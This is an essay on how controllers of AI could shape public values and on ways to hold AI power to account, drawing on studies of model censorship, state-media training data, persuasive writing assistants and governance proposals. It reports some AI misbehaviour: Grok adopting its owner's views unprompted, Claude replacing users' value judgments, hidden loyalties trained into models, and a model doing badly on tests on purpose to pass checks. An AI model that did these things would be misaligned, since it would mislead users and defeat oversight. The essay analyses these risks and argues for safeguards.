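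Consent is normally evidence that an arrangement is good, because people are more likely to accept good arrangements than bad ones. Suppose a population has a 90% chance of approving of a good ruler and a 30% chance of approving of a bad one. An observer who starts with even odds and learns that the people approve should think the ruler is 75% likely to be good. But if a bad ruler's tutors and assistants can raise his chance of approval to 90% as well, the observer learns nothing from the approval and should stay at 50%.

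Dismissing dependent people's wishes would be dangerous, because any would-be liberator could then ignore what they say, and some dependent people may be happy with a life that outsiders find narrow. A more modest test is whether people keep a preference after learning how they acquired it and getting a real chance to live differently. A controller can prevent this test by hiding that history or withholding the alternatives.

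### The document that describes how a model should behave

Developers write long documents about how their models should act, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. They use these documents to produce training examples, so a change of wording can alter the advice that hundreds of millions of people get. Suppose a woman asks whether to turn down a promotion to look after her father. Depending on the document, the model might favour personal independence, favour family duty, or ask what matters most to her. Even the last response reflects a view about how people should live.

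A company can change its model's training with the agreement of a few employees, and every user gets the new version. By contrast, a government that wants to change a school textbook usually has to work through publishers and teachers, some of whom will object. The document that guides a model's training therefore gives the company power over its users, even when the people who write it mean well.

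Models differ in outlook. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. Each model then read its own description in a new conversation and judged whether the writer seemed to think well or badly of the person. This method avoids asking models about their politics directly, because their answers to such questions tend to change with the wording.

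American models answering in English were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese, which were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured people associated with equality and environmental protection, while xAI's Grok was relatively favourable to people associated with national sovereignty. In China, Baidu's model was closer to official positions than Alibaba's, perhaps because Alibaba wanted to sell abroad.

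Buyl and colleagues studied models from 2024 and did not try to identify what caused the differences they found. These could come from deliberate choices, from the text each company collected, or from assumptions that staff never noticed they were making. The effect on users is much the same whatever the cause, but a controller that deliberately tried to shape values could presumably produce larger differences.

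### What governments require

The Chinese government's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that harms the nation's image. Companies must pass a security assessment before they offer a service that could influence public opinion, and must retrain models that produce illegal content. Several companies tightened their filters during a campaign that the internet regulator ran between April and July 2025.

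Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No model from outside China refused more than 3%. Some Chinese models also gave false answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons.

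The gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics, so general caution or weak technology can't explain all of it. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one released before the regulation took effect. Pan and Xu warn that this doesn't prove the regulation caused the refusals, since ChatGLM's academic origins might explain its lower refusal rate.

A later experiment shows more clearly which requests the models refuse. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and varied only the place names and the word for the government. The table shows how often four Chinese and four American models refused the English versions.

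| Developers | Request set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86% | 24% | 28% |
| American | 23% | 0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese model Kimi gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city, but refused when the cities were Chinese and pointed the user to official channels. The Chinese models refused 60% of requests to help organise other people, compared with 33% of requests to help express an opinion. They refused 54% of requests to help organise people even when the aim was to support the government.

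These refusals might shape values as well as block actions. If an assistant helps someone write complaints but never helps her gather signatures, she may come to see politics as something people comment on rather than do together. No study has followed users long enough to find out whether this happens. The models also avoided the request without openly refusing in 23% of political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English, and users may not recognise an evasive answer as a restriction.

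The United States has used its purchasing power instead. In July 2025 President Trump issued an order against "woke" AI in the federal government. The order requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and not to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. The White House budget office followed with a memo to agencies. On October 20, 2026 the Pentagon sent its buyers template contract language, told them compliance was mandatory, and instructed them to get enough information from sellers to check compliance.

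The American order is much narrower than the Chinese regulation, because it covers only what the government buys and a company can decline to sell. But training a separate model for one customer is expensive, so a company that wants federal contracts may change the model that everyone uses. The exception for judgments that users can see is sensible because it rewards openness. The order's weakness is that someone in government has to decide what counts as neutral, and its own example of dogma comes from the president's opponents. Buyl and colleagues had warned that rules requiring neutrality could be used politically in this way, because nobody has a neutral definition of neutrality.

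### What a model learns from

A government can also influence models it doesn't regulate, by filling the web with text that developers later collect. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced this process in six studies. The researchers compared a large public collection of Chinese web pages, of a kind that developers train on, with articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million pages, or 1.64% of the total, shared long passages with those articles. That is roughly 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

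Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread across the web, so a developer couldn't remove them just by blocking official sources.

To test the effect, the researchers gave a small open-weight Llama model extra training on state-scripted articles. After only 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but the retrained model denied it and described China as a "people's democracy".

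Commercial models show a similar pattern. Waight and colleagues report on their project's website that human judges compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, and found the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75% of the time. Across 37 countries whose language is spoken mostly within that country, the less free the press was, the more favourable models' answers in that language were to the government. This second result is only a correlation, and the researchers think governments have so far influenced models mostly by accident. Now that the effect is public, governments have a reason to influence them deliberately.

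Small languages seem easiest for controllers to dominate. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collected 118 million state media articles, found that such articles make up as much as 17.8% of the web text available in Uyghur. The Chinese government has subjected Uyghurs to mass detention, and a Uyghur speaker who asks an AI about her people's history may get an answer that draws heavily on that government's account.

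Assistants that search the web can also draw on state media after training. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found no general preference for state media in AI citations. But when people in 16 countries asked in their national language, the systems cited that country's state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of readers. Questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as questions in English.

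Developers can choose which opinions a model learns from by filtering its training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers removed Russian-language pages on subjects such as LGBT rights, where Russian law punishes one side of the argument. They had good reasons, but a controller with worse motives could use the same kind of filter to remove criticism of itself.

### Instructions that users can't see

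A company can change a model's behaviour within minutes, without retraining it, by editing its system prompt, the hidden instructions that the model reads before each conversation. In May 2025, xAI blamed remarks about "white genocide" by its chatbot Grok on an unauthorised change to these instructions, and began publishing them. In July, xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could support. Within days Grok was praising Hitler in public posts, and xAI apologised and removed the instruction.

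That same month, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about topics like the war in Gaza. xAI explained that when people asked the model for its opinion, it looked up what the company or Musk had said so that its answer would match. Apparently nobody had told it to do this. If that is right, an obedient model may pass on its controller's opinions without being asked to.

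Developers with other politics have also misjudged such changes. In 2024 Google suspended Gemini's generation of pictures of people after its efforts to make them diverse produced historically absurd results, including Black soldiers in Nazi uniform. The public noticed all these cases because the results were bizarre, but a slight and consistent preference would be much harder to notice.

Experiments with writing assistants suggest that an assistant's slight preference can also change the user's views. In an early experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others used an assistant that had hidden instructions to argue for one side and suggested how to continue whenever they paused.

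People who wrote with an AI assistant were about twice as likely to argue for the side it favoured as people who wrote alone. Laziness explains only part of this, because people with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences without help on average, and the effect remained among those who took their time. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Most thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced.

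A later study by some of the same researchers, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, found the same kind of shift in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions, on which many people have firm opinions. Warning participants about the bias beforehand or telling them afterwards did not reduce the effect. The lead author, Sterling Williams-Ceci, said in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that this surprised the team, because such warnings do help against misinformation.

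One possible reason that writing with AI can shift people's opinions is that they help produce the argument. According to *Reactive Writers* (2026), people who write with AI stop searching their own memories for ideas and start judging and expanding what the AI offers. They may then remember the finished argument as their own. The studies of this effect measured opinions soon after a single session, so they don't show that years of writing this way would change someone's deeper values. But people write emails and essays every day, so a controller could try to influence them without waiting for them to bring up politics.

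### Tutors and companions

The best evidence that a state can shape young people's values comes from school textbooks. Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced a new high school curriculum, one group of provinces at a time. In *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), the economist Davide Cantoni and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University and compared those who had studied under the new curriculum with those who had just missed it. They found that the new textbooks had made students more positive about China's system of government and more sceptical of free markets, as the government intended, but had failed to change their views on ethnic minorities and the environment.

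An AI tutor could do more than a textbook to shape a child's values, because it can see which lessons the child resists and try another approach. It could also report the resistance. In December 2025 xAI and the government of El Salvador announced a plan to bring Grok to more than a million students in over 5,000 public schools. There is no sign that either intends to indoctrinate the students, but xAI had twice that year lost control of the political views Grok expressed.

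Companion products influence people through affection rather than authority. A 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, found that 72% of teenagers in the United States had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. In February 2023, the company behind Replika, one such product, removed its erotic conversation. Many users said their partner had become a cold stranger, and the company soon restored the old version for existing customers. The episode shows how much people can care about a personality that a company is free to edit. Replika's users protested because the change was sudden, and they might not have noticed the same change spread over two years.

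People already often ask ordinary AI assistants for moral judgments. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their value judgments with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of one of the three.

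In the worrying conversations about values, users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude gave confident verdicts, such as calling the partner toxic, and users rarely argued. Some users sent messages Claude had written and then regretted it, saying "it wasn't me". Users gave the risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case in which Claude had changed someone's values. But their method could confirm a case only if the user recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation. A person who had fully adopted the AI's values would see no harm to report, so the method would miss the most successful value shaping.

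One difficulty with hidden political persuasion is that people seldom raise political subjects with an assistant, but they do ask about private disputes with spouses, parents, bosses and neighbours. The study also suggests that a controller that wanted a more obedient population might get further by consistently advising people to defer to authority in those disputes than by praising the government.

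### Deciding which models people can use

Like persuasion, value shaping works better on people who have nothing to compare their assistant with. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, and the American order of June 2026 against foreign use of Fable 5 showed that a supplier's government can also remove a model from other countries. A controller doesn't need a perfect barrier, because most people will probably use the local model if using a foreign one is slow or slightly risky.

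People who depend on a controller may eventually stop wanting anything other than what it allows them. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested this in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019) by giving university students in Beijing 18 months of free access to the uncensored internet. Free access alone had almost no effect. About half the students never used it, and those who did spent hardly any time on foreign news. Their behavior is consistent with adaptive preferences, in which people stop wanting what they can't have, but a government could have cited it as proof that students didn't mind censorship.

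Chen and Yang also encouraged some students to read foreign news for a few months, with quizzes and small rewards. Those students kept reading after the rewards stopped, told their friends what they had learned, and became more critical of the government. Their earlier lack of interest was real but easy to reverse. A controller would therefore have reason to keep its people from even brief contact with a rival's AI.

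### Why a controller would bother

Winning people's approval is often cheaper than controlling them by force. If a controller had 50 million subjects and 10% of them would resist its rule, watching and restraining the resisters at $20,000 each per year would cost $100 billion a year. Spending $100 a year on each subject's education and entertainment would cost $5 billion, and if that halved the number of resisters, it would save $50 billion.

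By the same calculation, the motive for shaping disappears if restraint becomes cheap enough. If robots and automated surveillance cut the cost of restraint to $1,000 per resister, halving the number of resisters would save only $2.5 billion, less than the shaping costs. But shaping could become cheaper too. If people already use the controller's assistant all day, the controller could shape their values by changing the assistant's instructions, without a separate programme.

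Controllers would gain more from shaping the values of children than of adults, because children don't remember other arrangements and can grow up thinking that the controller's rule is natural. A ruler who expects to be gone in five years gains little from changing six-year-olds, but one who expects to rule for fifty years could govern mostly people his tutors had raised. Loyal people are also less likely to move to a rival's territory, which would matter as long as their work was valuable.

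Some rulers want admiration for its own sake. Saparmurat Niyazov, who ruled Turkmenistan until 2006, renamed January after himself and made his book of spiritual guidance compulsory in schools and driving tests, with no obvious financial gain. A controller who had every material comfort might still want people to love him, and obedient AI would be a much more effective tool for this than a compulsory book. But he might get little pleasure from praise he had ordered, and a controller who wanted sincere respect would have a reason to leave people free to withhold it.

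### A dozen cultures or one?

Twelve controllers with twelve sets of tutors might produce twelve populations that could hardly understand one another. Or their models might be so alike that everyone drifted towards one culture. A simple model shows what this depends on. Let D be the distance between a controller's preferred values and the world average. Each year, contact with outsiders removes a fraction m of the difference between its people and that average, while the controller's shaping closes a fraction s of the gap between its people and its preferred values. If the average stays put, the people settle at a distance from it of

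D × s / (s + m)

Without shaping by the controller, outside contact eventually brings people's values to the world average. If shaping moves people 5% of the way toward the controller's preferred values each year, and outside contact moves them 5% of the way toward the world average, they end up halfway between the two. If the controller reduces the effect of outside contact to 1% a year, they end up 83% of the way to its preferred values. Keeping a culture separate therefore takes continual effort, isolation or both.

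Today's AI seems to increase the mixing. Developers collect much of the same web text, most of it in English. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), 118 people in India and the United States wrote about subjects such as food and festivals, some of them with AI suggestions. The suggestions made Indian participants write more like Americans. According to *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), their accounts of their own festivals and foods became more generic or exoticised. It also cites work showing that essays become more alike when the model's suggestions are less varied, so a developer could reduce the effect by making the suggestions more varied.

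The experiment was small, and people can write like Americans without wanting what Americans want. But the way Indians described their festivals changed without anyone intending it. Most of the pressure towards one culture may come from defaults of this kind, in areas where no controller has a strong opinion.

Controllers would put their effort into the few subjects that affect their power. The petition experiment fits this pattern, since the Chinese models were fairly willing to help with politics in Canada or an invented country and were strict mainly about China. Twelve controllers might therefore produce people with similar tastes, jokes and ideas about romance but incompatible beliefs about who should rule.

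These blocs wouldn't have to follow national borders. Liu and colleagues point out that anyone who downloads a model also gets any restrictions built into its weights. A school in Kenya that ran a free Chinese or American model could import some of its developer's politics, even if neither government had any interest in Kenya.

### How long could shaped values last?

People can keep the values a state taught them after that state is gone. In *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007), the economists Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln compared Germans from the former East and West. After reunification, people from the East were still much more likely to want the state to provide for them. The gap was shrinking, and the economists estimated it would take one or two generations to close. Some of the gap may reflect the East's higher unemployment rather than what its schools had taught.

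A gap that closes in 20 to 40 years can last for much of a person's life, but that is a short time in the history of a civilisation. Past rulers could rarely prevent this kind of drift, because they died and their successors wanted other things. Niyazov's successor, for example, gradually dropped Niyazov's book from schools and promoted his own books.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI could remove these limits. By AGI they mean AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people can. An institution made of such systems wouldn't age, and it could store a detailed record of its founders' values. It could also keep an AI that reasons as the founders did, or even a simulation of their brains, to settle cases they never foresaw. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of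 years, and plausibly trillions.

Digital copying is central to the argument. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of its values and regularly resets them all to the majority version. If each copy has a 1% chance of corruption between checks, the chance that a majority is corrupt is about 0.03%. With seven copies, it is about one in three million. These figures assume that the copies fail independently. A flaw shared by all the copies, such as a founder's mistake in the original, would survive every check.

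The argument is about what would be possible, and it depends on alignment methods that work extremely well and an institution that nobody can overthrow. Finnveden and colleagues write that most of the world's economic and military powers could set up such an institution together and give it the means to defend itself. A dozen controllers could do that by treaty, and might agree to preserve twelve separate sets of values, each in its own territory.

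Without such a treaty, each controller's values would last only as long as no rival defeated it, and competition might change what the controllers wanted. An institution could also keep its own goals perfectly while its subjects' values drifted, but it could then use an immortal AI tutor to correct each new generation.

### Is this worse than an ordinary upbringing?

Everyone gets their first values from people they didn't choose. Parents teach children a religion before they can judge it, and every school decides which historical figures students should admire. A child whom nobody had influenced would have no language and no standards to choose by, so she wouldn't be free. If it is wrong for AI tutors to shape children's values, there must be a reason beyond the fact that they influence them.

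In an ordinary upbringing, there are limits on how much any one person can shape a child's values, and a controller might remove them. Parents and teachers disagree with one another, and children meet classmates from other homes. Parents also get old, while their children grow up and argue back. A single AI that served as a person's tutor, friend, adviser and news source from childhood would combine influences that are usually separate, and it would answer to a controller who didn't love the child.

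AI could also give children a freer upbringing. A girl in a strict village could ask an assistant how people live elsewhere and get a patient answer in her own language. Sharma and colleagues think assistants should help people work out their own values instead of teaching them approved ones. A parent might object that this also teaches a particular view of life, in which everyone chooses for themselves. That seems fair, though people who choose for themselves can still adopt their parents' way of life.

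If a company publishes the document that describes its model's values, parents can object to specific sentences and competitors can offer alternatives. When Grok began praising Hitler, outsiders could quickly find the suspect line because xAI had been publishing Grok's instructions since May. Buyl and colleagues recommend such disclosure instead of enforced neutrality, along with efforts to stop a few companies from dominating the market.

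A published document is only useful if the model follows it, so outsiders also need to test the model and have some way to act on what they find. China's rules for AI are public, but a Chinese user who asks a Chinese model to help organise a petition against them will probably get a refusal.

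## What could hold a dozen controllers to account?

A controller is accountable if someone it does not command can find out what it is doing and make it stop. In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher distinguishes implicit checks on power, such as a ruler's need for willing soldiers, from explicit ones, such as a constitution, and asks whether the explicit checks will be enough once automation has removed the implicit ones. Explicit checks took centuries to develop among people working at human speed, and Rose Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours that a controller with a vast, fast AI workforce might get round them.

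### When rivals protect the public

If the old checks fail, the controllers might still check one another. In 1215 England's barons made King John accept Magna Carta, which allowed 25 of them to seize his castles if he broke its terms. The charter did little for the unfree peasants who made up most of England's population. In 1867 Britain's Conservative government gave the vote to many working men in the towns, partly to outdo the Liberals. This rivalry helped ordinary people because both parties wanted their support.

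Controllers of AI would probably behave the same way. A company that competes for customers has a reason to reveal that a rival spies on its users. If people have nothing the controllers want, each controller will still try to stop its rivals from growing but will have little reason to care how those rivals treat their people.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that nineteenth-century elites shared power because they feared revolution. People would not have believed a promise of money, because the elites could stop paying once the danger had passed, so the elites gave them the vote. Suppose a revolt would be worth 30 units a year to the people, after its costs. The elite can pay them 60 units a year, but does so only in years when the people are organised enough to revolt. If that happens every other year, they can expect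 30 a year and have no reason to revolt. If it happens one year in ten, they can expect only 6. They should then revolt while they can, unless the elite gives them something that is hard to take back, such as the vote.

People whose work AI may soon replace are in much the same position as those who can revolt one year in ten. They can still strike and vote effectively, but perhaps only for a few more years, so a lasting say over AI is worth more to them than a promise of payments. But British workers kept the vote partly because the country still needed them. People who win a say over AI just before they lose their leverage would need some other way to protect it.

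*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a new separation of powers among four actors: people, the state, enterprises and advanced AI systems. Each can hold economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative or physical power, and each should be able to check the others. The paper counts AI as an actor because of its effects on society, without claiming that it is conscious or a person. The model assumes a liberal democracy, so it would fit only some of the dozen controllers. It is also weaker if AI obeys whichever state or company owns it, because AI could be a separate check only if it sometimes refused its owner's orders.

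### AI that puts the law before its owner

Cotra proposes requiring companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Internal controls would make it hard for the chief executive, or anyone else, to secretly train a model to do otherwise, and a third party would check both the training and the controls. A general who ordered an AI army to surround parliament would then face the kind of refusal that has stopped past coups.

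Requiring AI to follow the law works only as well as the law itself. Two American courts reached opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's action against Anthropic after months of argument, and an AI might have to settle such a question in seconds. A ruler who controlled the legislature could legalise whatever he wanted before ordering it. In China, a law-following model would help enforce censorship. The rule would therefore restrain companies in well-governed countries most and autocrats least.

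A controller could also obey the rule in public and train a secret loyalty into the model. Detecting that loyalty would take far more access than outside auditors now have. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra describes METR's recent study of the risk that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI could lose control of their AI. METR had to justify every question in advance and could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact anything they wanted. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints. METR has also placed an employee inside a company for three weeks, which is better, but three weeks is still a short time to find something that skilled people have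 hidden.

Hadshar warns that audits for secret loyalties could backfire by changing who seizes power. Suppose auditors make sure that no chief executive secretly controls the army's AI. If that AI openly obeys the president's every order, the audit has removed one of the president's rivals. Auditors would need to check which orders a system is built to accept, as well as whether it has secret loyalties.

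Developers already tell their models to refuse many illegal requests, but they write those instructions themselves and can change them. No government appears to require law-following AI of the kind Cotra describes.

### Selling every model that a company uses

Cotra would also require companies to offer for sale any model they use internally. Customers could then see how capable it was, and police, rivals and other governments could use it to defend themselves. A company could still be ahead in research, but it would no longer have exclusive use of a superhuman AI workforce.

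A company could evade this rule by charging a ruinous price, selling a weakened version under the same name, or keeping most of the chips. If it had enough chips to run a million copies and sold the use of 10,000, it would comply with the rule and keep 99% of the labour. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the non-profit AI Futures Project, has suggested a limit that would help, according to an interview write-up by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Companies might have to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and at most 20% for research. In the example above, customers would have 800,000 copies and the company 200,000.

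A harder problem is that some models are dangerous to sell. In 2026, Anthropic limited access to Mythos and the US government delayed the general release of GPT-5.6. Hadshar favours a policy narrower than general release, in which legislators, judges and investigative journalists can use frontier AI as well as the executive branch. They could then examine a powerful organisation's conduct at roughly its own speed, without criminals getting the same tools. This would not help much if the executive secretly had a stronger model.

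### Making several people agree

A controller could also make it impossible for anyone to take certain steps alone, such as copying a model's weights, changing its training targets or giving one project a large share of the chips. Cryptography can enforce this by splitting a digital key among five people so that any three can use it together, but no fewer.

Suppose each keyholder has a 10% chance of being corrupt. With one keyholder, the chance of corrupt control is also 10%. If three out of five must agree, the chance that enough of them are corrupt falls to about 0.9%. Requiring all five to agree would lower it to one in 100,000, but any one of them could then block an urgent repair. These figures assume that each keyholder's chance of being corrupt is independent of the others'. If a founder appoints all five, the real chance may be close to 10% again.

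Some important systems are already protected by rules that require several people to act together. The organisation that manages the internet's address book needs at least three of seven keyholders from around the world to use its master key. Two American officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile from a silo, which guards against a rogue officer, but the president can order the launch alone. An AI company's security rules may likewise stop a disloyal engineer without limiting the chief executive, so outsiders would have to hold some of the keys.

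### Chips that enforce agreements

A controller that dislikes an approval rule may try to break it in secret. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose building enforcement into AI chips. Their design would work like this:

1. The manufacturer seals each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure, together with a second chip called the guarantee processor.
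2. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt the data and sign statements about it with a secret key.
3. The guarantee processors in a data centre combine their records into a simple statement, for example that a training run used fewer than a certain number of operations. A rival can check the statement without learning how the company trained its model.
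4. The processor can also enforce rules, such as blocking any large training run that has no licence.
5. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate system erases the secret keys. It can also burn out microscopic fuses so that the AI chip never works again.
6. The processor has to install new software regularly, perhaps every three months, or it stops the AI chip from running.

The owner could set the rules alone, or a group of states could set them together and require several governments to approve each large training run. A leading country could also place its model on another country's chips in a form that the other country could use but not copy, and that the leading country could never withdraw. Foreign users could have kept Fable 5 in June 2026 under such an arrangement.

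All the parties would have to trust the design and the factories, so Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open and the supply chain monitored. They are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to be less secure. The chips could govern only the most advanced AI, since older chips without the enclosure would still work. It would also be hard to use the chips to prove that a model is harmless, because a developer might train the model to do badly on tests. Some AI chips already encrypt their work and can verify a few facts about it, but nobody is known to have built the whole system.

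The power to change the rules would be worth fighting over. If seven of twelve controllers could decide who received updates, they could refuse them to the other five, whose chips would stop working within three months. The seven could thus carry out, without violence, the kind of purge that game theory predicts. One protection, which Petrie and colleagues include as an option, would be to build in some uses that no later rule could forbid.

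### AI in the public's hands

Ordinary people would have more leverage if some AI worked for them. A personal agent could read a contract before its user signed it, notice that another assistant's advice favoured a sponsor, and find thousands of other customers willing to change supplier on the same day. Coordinating customers in this way could matter most, because a company can ignore one angry customer more easily than thousands.

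Most AI agents on sale in 2026 use a developer's model and run on that developer's chips, so the developer can change whose interests the agent serves. A law could require agents to serve their users as lawyers must serve their clients, though inspectors would have to check the agents for hidden loyalties.

A user who has downloaded an open-weight model has an agent that no company can retrain or withdraw. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* says that such models help prevent concentrated power but need strong defences against misuse. Controllers could weaken this check on their power by no longer publishing their best models. Because the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, a single decision by the Chinese government could stop much of the supply.

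Users would also need chips. The world has an estimated 17.1 million H100-equivalents, or about one for every 480 people. If governments reserved a tenth of them for public use, that reserve would provide about as much computing power as OpenAI used at the end of 2025. That is enough to train a strong public model, but it is only one H100-equivalent for every 4,800 people, so a personal agent would still be much weaker than a controller's whole workforce.

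Whoever allocated public chips would gain power too. Hadshar is wary of merging all AI development into one international institution. She and the philosopher Will MacAskill prefer something like Intelsat, the organisation through which many countries shared communications satellites from the 1960s. Their international body would hire several competing developers instead of building everything itself. Governments already lend researchers time on public supercomputers, but nothing like Intelsat exists for frontier AI.

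### What a share in AI would pay

Sharing the money has wider support. Saunders, in *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem*, lists Bernie Sanders, Donald Trump, Sam Altman and Elon Musk among those who want to spread AI's gains. Dario Amodei told fellow billionaires to support a good tax on AI now or expect a bad one "designed by a mob". In April 2026 Alex Bores, then a Democratic candidate for Congress in New York, proposed an AI dividend in case AI destroys jobs on a large scale, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026).

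*A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* recounts Altman's 2021 suggestion that companies pay a tax of 2.5% a year in their own shares, because they can manipulate reported profits. If private owners gave up 2.5% of their remaining shares each year and the public fund sold none, it would own 22% of the companies after ten years and just over half after 28.

The yearly payment to each person would be

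V × s × r / N

where V is the companies' total value, s is the public's share of it, r is the fraction of that value paid out each year and N is the number of people. The table assumes that the public owns 10% and the fund pays out 4% a year, either to 340 million Americans or to 8.2 billion people worldwide. The company values are assumptions too.

| Total value of AI companies | Per American, per year | Per person worldwide, per year |
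|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | $118 | $5 |
| $100 trillion | $1,176 | $49 |
| $1,000 trillion | $11,765 | $488 |

A 10% public share in AI companies would not replace anyone's wages until the companies were worth several times today's world economy, and even then only for the citizens of a rich country. The public would need a much larger share, or a tax on what AI produces.

The votes attached to a public fund's shares might be worth more than the money the shares pay. A fund with half the votes at an AI company could replace its directors, but at a founder-controlled company like Meta, even owning every ordinary share would not give it enough votes. A fund without votes can only pay people, and governments can cut those payments. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 its governor cut the payment roughly in half to help close a budget gap. The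 state's highest court allowed the cut, though Alaskans could still vote the governor out.

### How Plan A would spread control

The most detailed proposal for spreading control of advanced AI is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. It is a recommendation written as a story, in which the American and Chinese governments make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

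*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes the deal's first year, 2029. Owners of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare their chips, and the threshold later falls to about 2,800. Each country sends inspectors to the other's data centres. All new training stops while technicians install devices that can detect whether a data centre is training a model or only running one. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of the world's AI chips, and most other countries have joined what the story calls the Consortium.

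Training then resumes under observation. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that there would be two types of data centre. One would serve customers and keep their conversations private, and the connections between its chips would be too slow for efficient training. The other would do research and training, and inspectors from several countries would make sure its activity was logged and published. Companies would reveal "everything but the model weights", he said in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*.

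Under the plan, publishing the research also spreads control. Followers can copy the leaders' methods, and limits on the pace of progress keep the leaders from getting far ahead again, so dozens of companies in many countries reach the frontier. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that several companies in a single country are "a monopoly waiting to happen", because the government could nationalise them. Even ten companies in ten countries would leave everyone else powerless if outsiders couldn't see how they trained their AI or what they told it to do. A supreme court, for example, can't stop a president from using AI unconstitutionally if it doesn't know what the AI is doing.

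The inspections look affordable. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the computing power that matters is in large data centres, and that the equipment would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new one. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. A cheat could use the rest for a secret project. According to a reply posted on the authors' behalf under Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, such a project would have around a 10% chance of matching top human experts undetected before 2040, and the deal would have about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening by then.

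Dozens of companies would control AI for everyday purposes, but the United States and China would make the most important decisions. No global regulator would exist, and each government would supervise its own companies. In Alexander's account, the two countries set the limit on how capable AI may become, and other countries are observers with barely a vote. The United States and China could also destroy each other's new data centres if the deal failed.

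The plan's dividend follows the same ranking. Americans each receive $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035, while people elsewhere receive an average of $1,200 and $9,000. The authors don't consider this fair and call it a concession to political reality. Alexander gives different amounts for Americans, so the figures are best read as illustrations.

Around 2040, governments give AI systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, once researchers are sure that the systems can be trusted. Politicians still make policy, but the AI refuses to help anyone stage a coup. Hamamoto writes that by then people could no longer shut all of it down. The result looks like what Bostrom calls a singleton, with many companies and governments living under rules that none of them can break.

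### "Selective Optimism" and other objections

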